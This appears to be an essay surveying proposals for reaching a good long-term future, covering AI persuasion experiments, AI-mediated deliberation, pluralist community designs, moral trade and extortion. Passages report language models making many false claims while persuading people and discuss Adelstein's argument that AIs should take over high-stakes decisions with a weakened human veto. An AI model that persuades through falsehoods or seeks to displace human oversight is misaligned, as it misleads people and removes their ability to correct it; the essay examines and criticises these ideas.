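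Another plan in the essay is for philosophers to grade AIs on how well they reason, whatever conclusions they reach. The best AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. This works if people, and then AIs, can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. But small errors would build up. If each round kept 95% of what makes philosophy good, only about 36% would be left after twenty rounds. Adelstein gives about a 60% chance that the world could, in principle, build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Carlsmith points out in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AIs will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them, so people can't avoid the problem by doing all the philosophy themselves.

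### What experiments have found

Researchers have tested which arguments persuade people today, mostly on political questions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

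The researchers tried eight styles of persuasion. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to moral values did worse than that basic instruction. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Facts persuaded people more than psychological techniques did, but many of the supposed facts were wrong. Across all the conversations, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 62% accurate when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system designed for maximum persuasion would shift people's views by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a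 model to invent information didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed and compared it with debaters they had coached. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

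In these conversations, the persuader who made more claims usually won, which suggests that better arguments don't necessarily win by themselves. The tie shows that the rules also matter, because limiting how much each side can say, and how fast, removes an advantage unrelated to being right. The researchers tested each persuader alone, so nobody knows how people would have judged two equally fast AIs arguing on opposite sides.

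The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. This is reassuring about manipulation, but if true arguments lose their effect as quickly, a single good discussion won't change much in the long run either.

Experiments on deliberation are closer to what MacAskill has in mind, because the AI helps people reason together instead of arguing for one side. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reviews tests of the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts group statements from members' written opinions and revises them after members criticise them. The system helped people find common ground better than human mediators did, and groups were less divided afterwards. Its first drafts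 weighted majority and minority opinions proportionately, but its revisions tended to overweight the minority.

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some people thought through an issue with an AI before discussing it in a group. Discussion narrowed the gap between a group's most extreme opinions by 0.56 points on the study's scale when people had prepared with the AI, by 0.45 when they had prepared with a static version and by 0.37 in the remaining groups. On average, opinions moved in the same direction in all three conditions, so the AI doesn't seem to have steered people. A smaller experiment with 44 students tested *Agora* (2026), a tool for practising how to find a consensus. Students who used the full version said they were better at seeing other perspectives, and the policies they wrote acknowledged those perspectives more.

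These results support the view in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) that AI can help people deliberate while leaving the conclusions to them. But a narrower range of opinion isn't evidence of accuracy, because a group can narrow its range just by compromising. A better test would start many groups with different mixes of opinion. If members only compromise, each group should end near its own starting average, but if better arguments win people over, the groups should move towards the same view. There was a little of this in the Habermas Machine tests with a representative UK sample, where groups shifted in the same direction on certain topics. But a bias in the system or in British public debate could also have caused those shifts.

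All these experiments also test views on current policies, where learning facts can often settle the question. Someone who changes their mind about a housing policy after ten minutes usually still wants what they wanted before, such as affordable homes. Reflection on final values might take decades and lead people to lose their friends or their religion, and researchers have no known right answers to judge the results against.

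### Advisers or rulers

In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill said he expects people to hand more and more of their decisions to AI, including how to vote and how to handle ethical dilemmas. A handful of people in AI companies decide what these advisers are like. A completely obedient AI would work out what a user most wants at that moment. MacAskill would prefer one that helps users reflect on their values, though he thinks it would currently be a mistake for it to tell them that Kant was right. He also worries that AIs will keep flattering people in subtle ways, for example by reinforcing the ethical views they already hold. People might like such an adviser because it would shield their beliefs from challenge.

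Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions themselves, because he thinks even excellent advice wouldn't be enough. If superintelligent advisers said that the suffering of wild animals was a huge problem, most people would probably ignore them. People accept the corrections they mind least, so the errors they most want to keep will remain. Adelstein compares a human veto over wiser AIs to letting an amateur overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

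Under the proposal, people would hand over power only if they had strong evidence that the AIs had no hidden aims, were good at philosophy and would change their values only for good reasons. The AIs would also first have to prove themselves on less important decisions, such as those involved in running a company. The transfer could be gradual and democratic, perhaps through political rights for digital minds. Adelstein expects digital minds to vastly outnumber humans, in which case keeping all the power in human hands would disenfranchise far more beings than sharing it.

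Adelstein guesses that a future optimised for a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of one optimised for the right view, and that an unguided future would have less than 10% of the compromise future's value. The unguided future would then have less than 1% of the value of the optimal one. On these estimates, whether to hand over depends mostly on how bad a failed handover would be. If failure is worth nothing, handing over is better whenever it has more than a 1% chance of achieving the optimal future, which almost any plan would have. If failure does as much harm as success does good, the chance has to be just over 50%.

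One reader of the essay on Forethought's newsletter argued that whoever can rewrite the AIs could capture every institution at once. Adelstein replied that AIs under a company's or a state's control wouldn't be virtuous, so they wouldn't meet the conditions. The reader answered that the owners could make them virtuous, wait for the handover and then take control. This objection seems strong, because testing an AI's character doesn't show what somebody may do to it later. The essay proposes requiring AIs from several companies to agree on a plan, which would help against a single owner but less against owners who cooperate.

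The chess comparison is also misleading because anyone can see that Carlsen wins, but people have no similar way to tell that an AI has better moral judgement than they do. Adelstein discussed this with Moorhouse in a podcast that Forethought released on 4 September 2026. According to Forethought's summary, Moorhouse doubted that AIs grading other AIs would work as well as the plan needs. They also discussed whether people would select against moral conclusions they find weird, and so lock in something mediocre. This is a serious problem for the proposal because the people who would ignore strange moral advice would also choose which AIs to trust, and they would probably choose ones that agree with them.

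The two also debated whether humans should be able to take power back. The essay favours a legal way to do so if the handover happens early, similar to a constitutional convention. People could then correct a bad handover, as long as the AIs respected the law. But they could also reverse a good one as soon as the AIs did something right that most people hated, and Adelstein wants a handover largely because people reject correct advice that they dislike.

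## Many communities under shared rules

A long reflection and a handover to AIs are both ways of looking for answers that a whole society would then act on. Another design lets people who disagree live in separate communities with different ideals, under a few shared rules, and anyone who dislikes their community may leave it. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, MacAskill names three versions that could count as proposals for viatopia: the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", the blogger Scott Alexander's "Archipelago", and the "morally exploratory world" of MacAskill's own *What We Owe the Future*.

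### Nozick's framework for utopia

Nozick describes his version in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He begins with how much people differ, giving a long list that includes Moses, Picasso, Emma Goldman and Frank Sinatra. He doubts that any single kind of society would be best for all of them.

He then offers a thought experiment in which you can create any world, with any inhabitants, by imagining it. The inhabitants have the same power, so they can leave for worlds of their own. If you imagine a world where everyone waits on you, they will soon leave. A world lasts only if none of its members can imagine a better one that would itself last. In such a world, nobody can take much more from the others than they contribute, because the others would do better without that person. The group also can't give a valuable member much less than she contributes, because other groups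 would compete for her, as employers compete for skilled workers.

Real people have to found communities, recruit members and persuade them to stay. Communities that people dislike shrink or change their rules. Nozick writes that "utopia will consist of utopias" (quoted in Ramsahoye 2026, *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*). Because members choose to live in a community and can leave, it may be communist, puritanical or hierarchical, with rules that Nozick thinks no state could rightly impose on everyone. People may try to persuade everybody to join them, but they may not force anyone into their ideal.

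Nozick admits that the real world differs from his model: communities affect their neighbours, moving is costly, and some communities will hide the alternatives from their members. He accepts that a central authority would have to stop one community from invading another, but he says little about how that authority would work.

### Archipelago and the morally exploratory world

Alexander says much more about the authority. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), on his blog Slate Star Codex, he starts from a weakness in the liberal rule that people may do as they like if they don't harm others. A tobacco billboard doesn't harm anyone directly, but it leads more people to smoke. If governments act against indirect harms like this, every group can claim that its opponents' way of life damages society, restarting the fights that liberalism was supposed to end.

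His solution is an imaginary chain of uninhabited islands, where any group large enough to support itself can found a colony. Religious conservatives can ban films they find indecent, and dieters can keep doughnuts out of the office. A united government, UniGov, prevents the islands from fighting wars, polluting one another, or sending broadcasts to islands that don't want them. It guarantees everyone a free ticket out and runs a capital that admits anyone. It also taxes people who move to an island for its excellent schools and leave once their children have finished.

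MacAskill's version is closer to a programme for the existing world. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he wants more cultural and political variety, free speech so that better ideas can spread, and "fairly free migration" so that people can "vote with their feet". He suggests experimenting in charter cities, which have their own laws. In the footnote he says the core of his account is that individual free choice would lead the best societies to win out over time.

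Quillette's *The Problem with Longtermism* (2022) objected to using inhabited cities as laboratories. Consent can answer that objection for volunteers who move to an experimental city, but not for their children. The article also doubted that a wide range of ideologies would emerge in such cities by popular choice. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) complained that the only political experiment MacAskill mentions approvingly is Deng Xiaoping's special cities in China, and that he passes over the Tiananmen massacre.

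### Living with disagreement and learning from it

Alexander's main claim is that his design, Archipelago, accommodates disagreement. Catholics and Protestants can live in peace without settling who is right, and Archipelago would extend the same truce to whole ways of life. He hopes it would also help people search for utopia, but the truce would be worth having even if none of the communities ever improved.

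Nozick also argues that even if one kind of community were best for everybody, the best way to find it would be to try many and let people abandon the failures. MacAskill's argument depends on this claim, because a viatopia has to be on track for a near-best future. Suppose a tenth of all resources goes to communities that use them almost perfectly, at a value of 0.9, and the rest goes to pleasant but mistaken ones, at 0.05. If value adds up in proportion to resources, the whole is worth 0.135, far below the 0.5 that MacAskill's definition requires. Ramsahoye calls a permanent mixture of this kind "perpetual pluralism" and counts it as a lesser moral catastrophe. Someone who values variety for its own sake would rate it higher.

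History gives the discovery claim some support. More than two and a half million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, which was good evidence about the two systems. But migrants often move for reasons that have little to do with justice. Foreigners make up most of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates because wages there are far higher than at home, though neither country is a democracy and migrant workers have few rights. So migration can show that a place is terrible, but it's much weaker evidence about which of several tolerable places is best, and weaker still about harms to those who can't move, such as farm animals.

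Alexander also expects the threat of leaving to restrain oppressors, who will lose their workers if they don't relent. About six million Black Americans left the South between 1910 and 1970, yet legal segregation there lasted until protest, court rulings and federal laws ended it in the 1950s and 1960s. *Exit Voice and Empire* (2014) describes exit as fast and peaceful, and voice as slow and requiring persuasion and coalitions. The southern case suggests that people still need voice, partly because those who leave are no longer there to complain.

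Alexander points out that hardly anyone moves for the sake of a policy. Americans can move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and crime rates, and some would prefer Canada's policies, but they have jobs, friends and family where they are. He concludes that Archipelago isn't practical as a whole, though he would like the world to become somewhat more like it.

### When the growing community isn't the good one

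Low migration matters because communities also grow in other ways. Suppose two start at the same size. Life is better in A, whose population grows by 1% a year, but B presses its members to have large families and grows by 2%. Without migration, B is about 2.7 times as big as A after a century and about 138 times as big after five. Now let a fraction *m* of B's members move to A each year and adopt its habits. If *m* is less than the gap between the two growth rates, A's share of the total population eventually settles at

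*m* / (growth rate of B − growth rate of A)

If one in a thousand leaves B each year, A ends up with only 10% of the population. If one in two hundred leaves, A gets half. A takes over almost completely only if at least one in a hundred leaves. B can therefore win either by growing faster or by making it harder to leave.

Carlsmith's talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025) considers an extreme form of this worry. He separates two problems that people often confuse. In the first, rivals are in an arms race and can all gain from an agreement to stop. In the second, some agents, which Carlsmith calls locusts, might want growth for its own sake and so have no reason to agree to slow down. A group that wants to build something in a galaxy won't burn the galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, but locusts will. If wasteful speed is an advantage, locusts end up with more of space.

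Less extreme groups could have similar advantages. Carlsmith mentions agents who are willing to lie, who don't have to protect frail human bodies, or who never consider whether their methods cause suffering. Competition may also push ordinary communities towards valuing power for its own sake, since those that do will pursue it harder. Autocracies could gain an advantage too if loyal AIs replaced a ruler's human supporters. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib discuss this possibility in Forethought's podcast episode *Liberalism Forever*.

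Carlsmith isn't sure that a world of locusts would be worthless. The locusts would need great intelligence to build spaceships and fight rivals, and perhaps any sufficiently sophisticated mind is conscious. He still thinks the best futures would require strong limits on this kind of competition, but they frighten him because people with the power to impose them could also produce tyranny or stagnation.

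In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more optimistic. Carlsmith assumes that good futures need at least some powerful agents who care about good things. Goldstein and Salib reply that markets make people better off even when buyers and sellers are selfish, so welfare doesn't depend on good motives. They admit that their argument works best if welfare means getting what one prefers, and less well if it consists of pleasure or friendship. Oddly, the preference view also implies that locusts who trade efficiently and burn galaxies are doing well, because they are getting what they prefer.

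Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a community can shut out moral truth forever. A visionary who retreats to the desert to protect his beliefs may die without followers, but if he preaches to strangers, he may also learn from them. Communities that stay in contact with others should therefore spread further and improve. As Goldstein and Salib acknowledge, this holds only if open exchange favours true ideas over catchy ones. The persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt that it does.

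A common authority could try to link a community's success to its members' welfare. It might, for instance, give new land to the communities whose members live best, instead of to whoever arrives first, so that treating people well helps a community expand. But somebody has to measure welfare. If officials use surveys, a community can raise its score by creating members who are satisfied with anything. If they add up everyone's happiness, a community can win by creating enormous numbers of mildly happy minds, which is a good result only on some views of population ethics. Counting arrivals and departures avoids choosing a theory of welfare, but it rewards whatever attracts migrants. A link to welfare seems more useful as a minimum standard that denies new land to any community whose members are starving or terrorised, since, as Popper noted, evils like these are easier to agree on.

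### Children who can't leave

Alexander imagines a community of conservative Christians who raise their children never to leave, and a daughter there who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. Under UniGov's rules she can walk into an embassy and get a free flight to another island. If anyone blocks her way or threatens her family, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field".

This is no use to a child who doesn't know that other islands exist, or who believes that wanting to leave makes her wicked. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing. Every child must also take a class, taught by a UniGov representative, about the other communities and how to reach them. Nozick had also thought that children must somehow learn about the alternatives, but he saw that parents might consider it vital that their children never hear of a sexually free community a hundred miles away.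 UniGov lets communities block unwanted information from outside, and the compulsory class is a large exception to that rule.

Knowing about other ways of life may still not be enough to make leaving a community practical. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. Justice Douglas, dissenting in part, pointed out that a child might want to become a pianist or an astronaut, and said the court should ask the children what they wanted. Leaving also takes money. Hutterites in Canada hold their property in common, and in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that members expelled from their colony for joining another church could not claim a share of its property. Someone who would leave with no savings and few marketable skills has little practical ability to use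 a legal right to exit.

The authority must therefore do more than allow people to leave. It must make sure that children learn about other communities and get enough schooling to earn a living there. It must protect people from violence and threats, and give those who leave some money to start with. It must also guarantee that at least one decent community will accept them, because people can't use their right to leave if every other community refuses to let them in.

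All of these measures could fail if states gain the technology to design loyal citizens, as Ramsahoye fears. Such people could pass the UniGov class, have savings and a free ticket, and still never leave. The authority would have to regulate how communities create and alter minds.

That rule is hard to write, since every upbringing shapes what children want. Counting the people who leave isn't a sufficient test. The great majority of Amish children join the church as adults, but they might do so because they are content, afraid, or unprepared for anything else. A more promising test is whether a person can still change her mind when given a good reason. Parents could then teach their faith as fervently as they liked, but they couldn't edit a child's mind to make doubt impossible. Some believers would object that they owe their children unshakeable faith. The authority would have to overrule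 them, so it couldn't be neutral between all ways of life.

### Who guards the rules

An authority strong enough to do this could become tyrannical, but a weak one would let the largest community take over. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote part of Ramsahoye's essay, describes a related "symmetry problem". A community that closes its borders and filters its news is protected against a dominant foreign culture, but its members are trapped and can't learn from outsiders. Opening the borders frees them but exposes the community to takeover. The design works only if communities can block manipulation without blocking everything else, and Aggarwal thinks nobody yet knows whether that will be possible.

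Ramsahoye wants something like a democratic world federation, which would respect each community's independence as long as people could enter and leave. If a regime locked its members in, the federation could use targeted, non-violent measures against it. Ramsahoye thinks the federation might also have to exclude or even eliminate expansionist cultures if it couldn't contain them. This goes much further than Nozick, who leaves missionaries free to win over the whole world. It would also give officials dangerous discretion over who counts as expansionist.

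Distance makes enforcement harder. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes that past empires held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive, but news of a crime in another galaxy could take millions of years. The authority also can't rely on trouble being rare. If each star system had a one in a billion chance of going badly wrong, a hundred billion settled systems would still produce about a hundred disasters. One of them might spread everywhere if physics allows anyone to set off a chain reaction that destroys matter at the speed of light.

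The essay proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a short universal code. Settlers would have to respect property rights and could not endanger the universe or create astronomical suffering, but they would otherwise govern themselves. The AI would always be more powerful than its colony, and no new probe could leave without a copy of it. It could also enforce contracts between distant colonies.

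Forethought acknowledges that this would be a lock-in, and that the AI would have to watch every colony closely enough to detect weapons and unauthorised probes. Forethought would oppose its own plan if nobody could guarantee that the AIs would enforce only the narrow code. Choosing between one AI design and several also involves a trade-off. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. With a single design, there is a 1% chance that every colony loses its protection. Ten independent designs make that outcome almost impossible, but raise the chance that at least one design fails to about 9.6%. Several designs are therefore safer against local harms, such as a colony torturing its inhabitants, while a single design is safer against a weapon that could destroy everything, because one failure anywhere would be enough.

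The code as described doesn't include a right to leave one's community. A colony could raise its children to be unable to go elsewhere without breaking any of the code's rules, unless this caused astronomical suffering. The proposal might prevent the worst disasters, but it would give Nozick's competition between communities little chance to work. Adding a right to leave would require far more intrusive supervision, because the AI would have to inspect schools as well as shipyards.

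A reader of the forum copy of the essay suggested learning by experiment before anyone leaves the solar system. People would get ten times their present resources, see what went wrong, then get ten times more, and so on for about seven more steps until they reached their full share of the Sun's energy. Mistakes would show up while the communities were still close enough to correct them. This fits the spirit of Nozick's framework well, although some failures, such as a slow drift towards intolerance, might take longer to appear than people would be willing to wait.

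Even a good code will need revision, and the founders may start with a poor one. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a similar proposal for keeping the peace on Earth, concedes that the rules might have to exempt a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to get China to join. Goldstein and Salib want democratic institutions to govern the far future, with many federated levels of government and looser rules at the wider levels. They think democracy is especially good at correcting mistakes, because voters can notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge without knowing the best policy in advance.

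Goldstein and Salib warn that if every AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could create the most supporters. In a federation, a fast-growing community could then outvote the others and rewrite the rules meant to restrain it. They suggest denying votes to AIs that merely carry out a particular person's wishes. They also mention giving smaller groups extra weight, as the US Senate does, though a community could exploit that by splitting into many. Finally, they suggest protecting some rights from ordinary majorities. The right to leave is an obvious candidate, since communities losing members would have good reason to vote it away.

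## Shared power and trade between moral views

Communities with different ideals can trade with one another as well as leave one another alone, and MacAskill considers trade the most promising route to a near-best future. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he contrasted it with convergence, which can fail because people never reflect, reflect badly or ignore their own conclusions. *Compromise* requires less, because a minority with good values can bargain with everyone else and get much more of what it cares about than it could get with its own resources alone.

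The minority can be very small. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider groups as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today. They compare such a group to a multimillionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He has a tiny share of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because most owners would rather have his money.

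### Trading on a disagreement

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he wouldn't much mind giving up meat. He agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. By changing his diet, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year to poor people, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

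Direct opponents can trade too. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their donations would mostly cancel out, so both would prefer that all the money went to Oxfam. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites helped people trade votes. A supporter of Ralph Nader in a swing state could vote for Al Gore, and in return a Gore supporter in a safe state would vote for Nader. Ord finds it striking that such trades are so rare, given how much people trade because their tastes differ.

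### Nearby and distant resources

The gains from trade are largest when two groups want different things. Suppose one group cares about Earth, its wildlife and the next few centuries. The other group are total utilitarians, who want as many happy lives as possible, wherever they are, and so value resources linearly. Each group starts with a claim to half of everything. The Earth group swaps its claims on distant galaxies for the utilitarians' claims on the Milky Way. The utilitarians then have all but one of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies, and the Earth group has everything it cares about. MacAskill thinks each side in such a deal might get 99.99% of what it would have if it controlled everything.

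Other differences would support trade. People who want results soon can sell future resources to people willing to wait. People who want certainty can sell their claim to a galaxy that aliens may already have settled. And if most people care only a little about digital minds but could treat them well at low cost, a minority that cares a lot could pay the majority to do so.

The first deal is harder for a small minority to make. If the utilitarians start with 1% of everything, the Earth group already has 99% of the Milky Way and may not want the rest very much. The utilitarians would have to offer something else, such as earlier access to useful goods, and the majority could demand a lot in return. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a much smaller group could still get the distant galaxies, but this depends on how the two sides bargain.

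### Two kinds of happiness

Trade does less for groups that both value resources linearly. Suppose two equally rich groups of utilitarians disagree about which experiences are best. Neither has a part of the universe that it would give up cheaply. If each uses its own half to create its favourite kind of life, and sees no value in the other kind, each gets 0.5 of what it could have had with everything. If each thinks the other's kind of life is a tenth as good as its own, each gets

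0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

A deal helps both groups only if they can find a hybrid kind of life that each rates above 0.55. MacAskill doubts they usually could, because he expects the best lives on each view to be far better than lives that differ from them only slightly.

Some moral views combine well. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Two groups that care about worship but disagree about which god to worship can't combine their goals this way. Each could probably make a better deal with an environmentalist than with the other, even though the two religious groups seem more similar.

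If one of the two groups is right and they split the resources evenly, the future scores 0.55, which is roughly mostly great. If the group with the right view has only 10% of the resources, the future scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, well below the 0.5 required for a viatopia.

Much therefore depends on what share of people with linear views have the right one. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in *N* has the right altruistic preferences, about 10 in *N* of those with linear preferences will have them. This is because people who care about resources on a cosmic scale are unusually likely to be altruists today. By this guess, if one person in a thousand has the right values and everyone with easily satisfied values sells their distant galaxies, people with the right values would get about 1% of those galaxies. That is ten times their original share, but still very little.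 The advantage could also shrink, since enormous wealth may lead selfish people to want ever more galaxies or copies of themselves.

### Goods that everyone values a little

Another kind of deal might work better among people with linear preferences. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), by Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor, is about things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty. Most people don't care enough to pay for these things by themselves, but they may be willing to pay if everybody else does.

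In one thought experiment, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", a stand-in for whatever everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations. Everyone values their own simulations a thousand times as much as consensium and doesn't value other people's simulations at all. Acting alone, they all make simulations. If they all agree to make consensium instead, each gives up one galaxy worth 1,000 to them and gets a million galaxies worth 1 each, so everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards. By contrast, two equal groups that share a hybrid good can at most double what they get.

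The authors then add ordinary needs to the model. A person's utility is

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

where *x* is the person's spending in dollars on basics such as food and shelter, *y* is their spending on simulations of themselves, and *g* is everybody's total spending on consensium. The world has $100 trillion. A dictator who owns it all buys basics until another dollar of them adds only 0.025, as much as a dollar of simulations would. This happens at $400, and the rest goes on simulations. Ten billion people with $10,000 each do the same if they act separately.

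If they coordinate, everyone else matches each dollar a person gives. That person's dollar then leads to $10 billion of consensium, which adds 0.05 to their utility. This is twice what a dollar of simulations adds, so everyone stops buying simulations and cuts their spending on basics to $100 each.

| Who controls the $100 trillion | Basics | Self-simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
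| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Each person in this model values simulations five billion times as much as consensium, so consensium is worth buying only if at least five billion people take part. The authors think ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. They tentatively conclude that societies should spread power widely and get better at coordinating.

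Spreading power among people who can't coordinate can lead to less spending on shared goods than concentrating it would. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of what they spend on themselves plus the square root of everybody's total spending on a shared good. A dictator would spend half of all resources on the shared good. Ninety-nine people with equal shares who can't coordinate would spend only 1% on it, because each of them also has their own wants to satisfy. If they could coordinate, they would spend 99%.

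The results also depend on people's preferences. If everybody wants a fixed amount for themselves before they care about anything else, a dictator needs that amount only once, while a large population needs it many times over, so a dictator may give more to the shared good even if the population can coordinate. Other people may spend a fixed share of their income on good causes, however much good each dollar does, and coordination wouldn't change what they give. According to the paper, people typically behave like this today, which seems a serious problem for the model. The paper's reply is that people rich enough to have satisfied their other wants will spend mostly on whatever they value linearly.

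Coordinating to fund shared goods is difficult because everyone would rather let others pay. A contract that needs all of a million people to sign will fail if one refuses. If it needs only 90% of them, each person can hope to be among the 10% who don't pay. People might edit their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody asks them to contribute. Researchers who looked for a voluntary scheme that avoids these problems didn't find one, so they favour governments that can tax people for shared goods they vote for. A world of millions of independent communities would need a common authority with this power.

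Forethought also discusses coordination with beings elsewhere in the universe, which may be large enough to contain vast numbers who reason much as we do. Under some decision theories, people should treat their own choice as evidence about what such beings will choose. Someone's decision to fund consensium, or to free-ride, is then evidence that many others are doing the same. This reasoning could persuade even a dictator to fund consensium. MacAskill told Wiblin that the idea makes him more optimistic, but that he wouldn't put too much weight on it because its premises about decision theory and cosmology are so controversial.

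Even if people coordinate, they may not choose the best goods. They might punish wrongdoers excessively, or leave huge regions of space as empty nature reserves. They may also prefer to coordinate with a smaller group. A nationalist who values a national project 100 times as much as consensium does better by joining a billion fellow nationals than ten billion people worldwide.

### Enforcement, bans and timing

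Paul and Victoria are friends and can trust each other, but strangers need a way to check that the other side keeps its promise. Ord suggests that each side could put money in escrow and lose it if they cheat. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make contracts "iron-clad" and to find deals that people would have missed.

A minority can't use contracts to buy what it most wants if the law forbids the sale. Most rich countries ban the sale of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, though Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that these drugs may do little social harm, and some people value them highly. A future majority might likewise ban some blissful state that a minority considers the best thing in the universe. This is a problem for the proposal about shared goods, because a government strong enough to tax everybody for them could also impose such a ban.

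The timing of a deal also matters, because people who aren't yet rich might accept a comfortable life and leave the distant galaxies to others. Once they have that life, they may want galaxies as well. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes deals that people could make before they know how things will turn out. The United States and China, for example, could agree on a fixed division of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise get everything. Uncertainty makes such a deal attractive but also risky, since the two governments would be fixing the division before they had worked out what the resources were good for.

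### Paying people to stop

MacAskill's biggest worry about spreading power and relying on trade is extortion. He thinks that with better ways to make agreements, people who care about animals could pay meat-eaters enough to end factory farming, because hardly anyone wants the suffering for its own sake. But Wiblin pointed out that someone could then demand money from the people who care about animals by threatening to open the worst possible factory farm, and they wouldn't know whether he would have opened it anyway.

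This is an extreme case of what Ord calls a lack of *counterfactual trust*. Even Victoria can't be certain that Paul would have kept eating meat without the deal. *Counterfactual Trust*, a blog post on the problem, gives the example of a neighbour whose house extension would block your view of the ocean. If he really wants the extension, but less than you want the view, you both gain when you pay him not to build it. If he proposed it only to get your money, he is extorting you. The two cases differ only in what he would have done without the payment, which is hard for you or a court to find out.

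Carbon markets have had a similar problem. Under the Kyoto Protocol, some Russian chemical plants could earn credits by destroying waste gases that warm the climate, so they produced more of those gases. Animal advocates could try to avoid this by paying only for farms that were open before they announced the scheme. But other farmers might open new farms to meet the demand for meat, and anyone who expected another scheme could open a farm before it was announced.

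Carrying out threats can do great damage. Suppose people use 99% of all resources ideally and the other 1% to carry out the worst threats they can. If bads and goods have equal weight, the value of the future falls from 1 to 0.98. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, it falls to −0.01, slightly worse than extinction, as Forethought notes in a similar calculation. With MacAskill's draft weights of 4 to 10, it falls to between 0.89 and 0.95. With a weight of 10, the future would no longer be mostly great if carrying out threats used more than about 4.5% of resources.

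Threats that nobody carries out are harmful too. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that the law can easily prevent this. Legal systems punish threats of violence, but none has a rule that covers every threat to destroy something of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill haven't studied the problem in depth, and they say researchers are reluctant to publish on it because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. The case for compromise seems weakest here, since the plan could turn out worse than extinction if nobody solves the problem.

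### One ruler or many

A single ruler could forbid extortion, but the usual argument for concentrating power is that it makes catastrophe less likely. If many groups can build a dangerous superintelligence or an engineered virus, one reckless group is enough to cause a disaster. If ten groups each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 18%, compared with 2% for a single group. A commenter in the forum discussion *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* also worries that rival powers in space would fight, threaten each other and waste resources on competition. They would prefer one joint superintelligence with a "moral parliament" in which the United States and China each have some influence.

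MacAskill replies that a single ruler might keep humanity alive but would be unlikely to steer it to a near-best future, because he expects dictators to make moral errors and have bad character. Wiblin adds that even in ordinary organisations, people who gain influence stop hearing the disagreement that used to improve their ideas. Trade can't make up for a ruler's errors either, because nobody else has anything to bargain with.

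Which side is right depends on how dangerous the period is. If each of ten groups has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, a single ruler is the better choice only if a future that avoids catastrophe would be at least 83% as good under that ruler as under shared power. MacAskill's points about dictators make that hard to believe. But if the chance were 20% per group, the ruler's future would need to be only about 13% as good.

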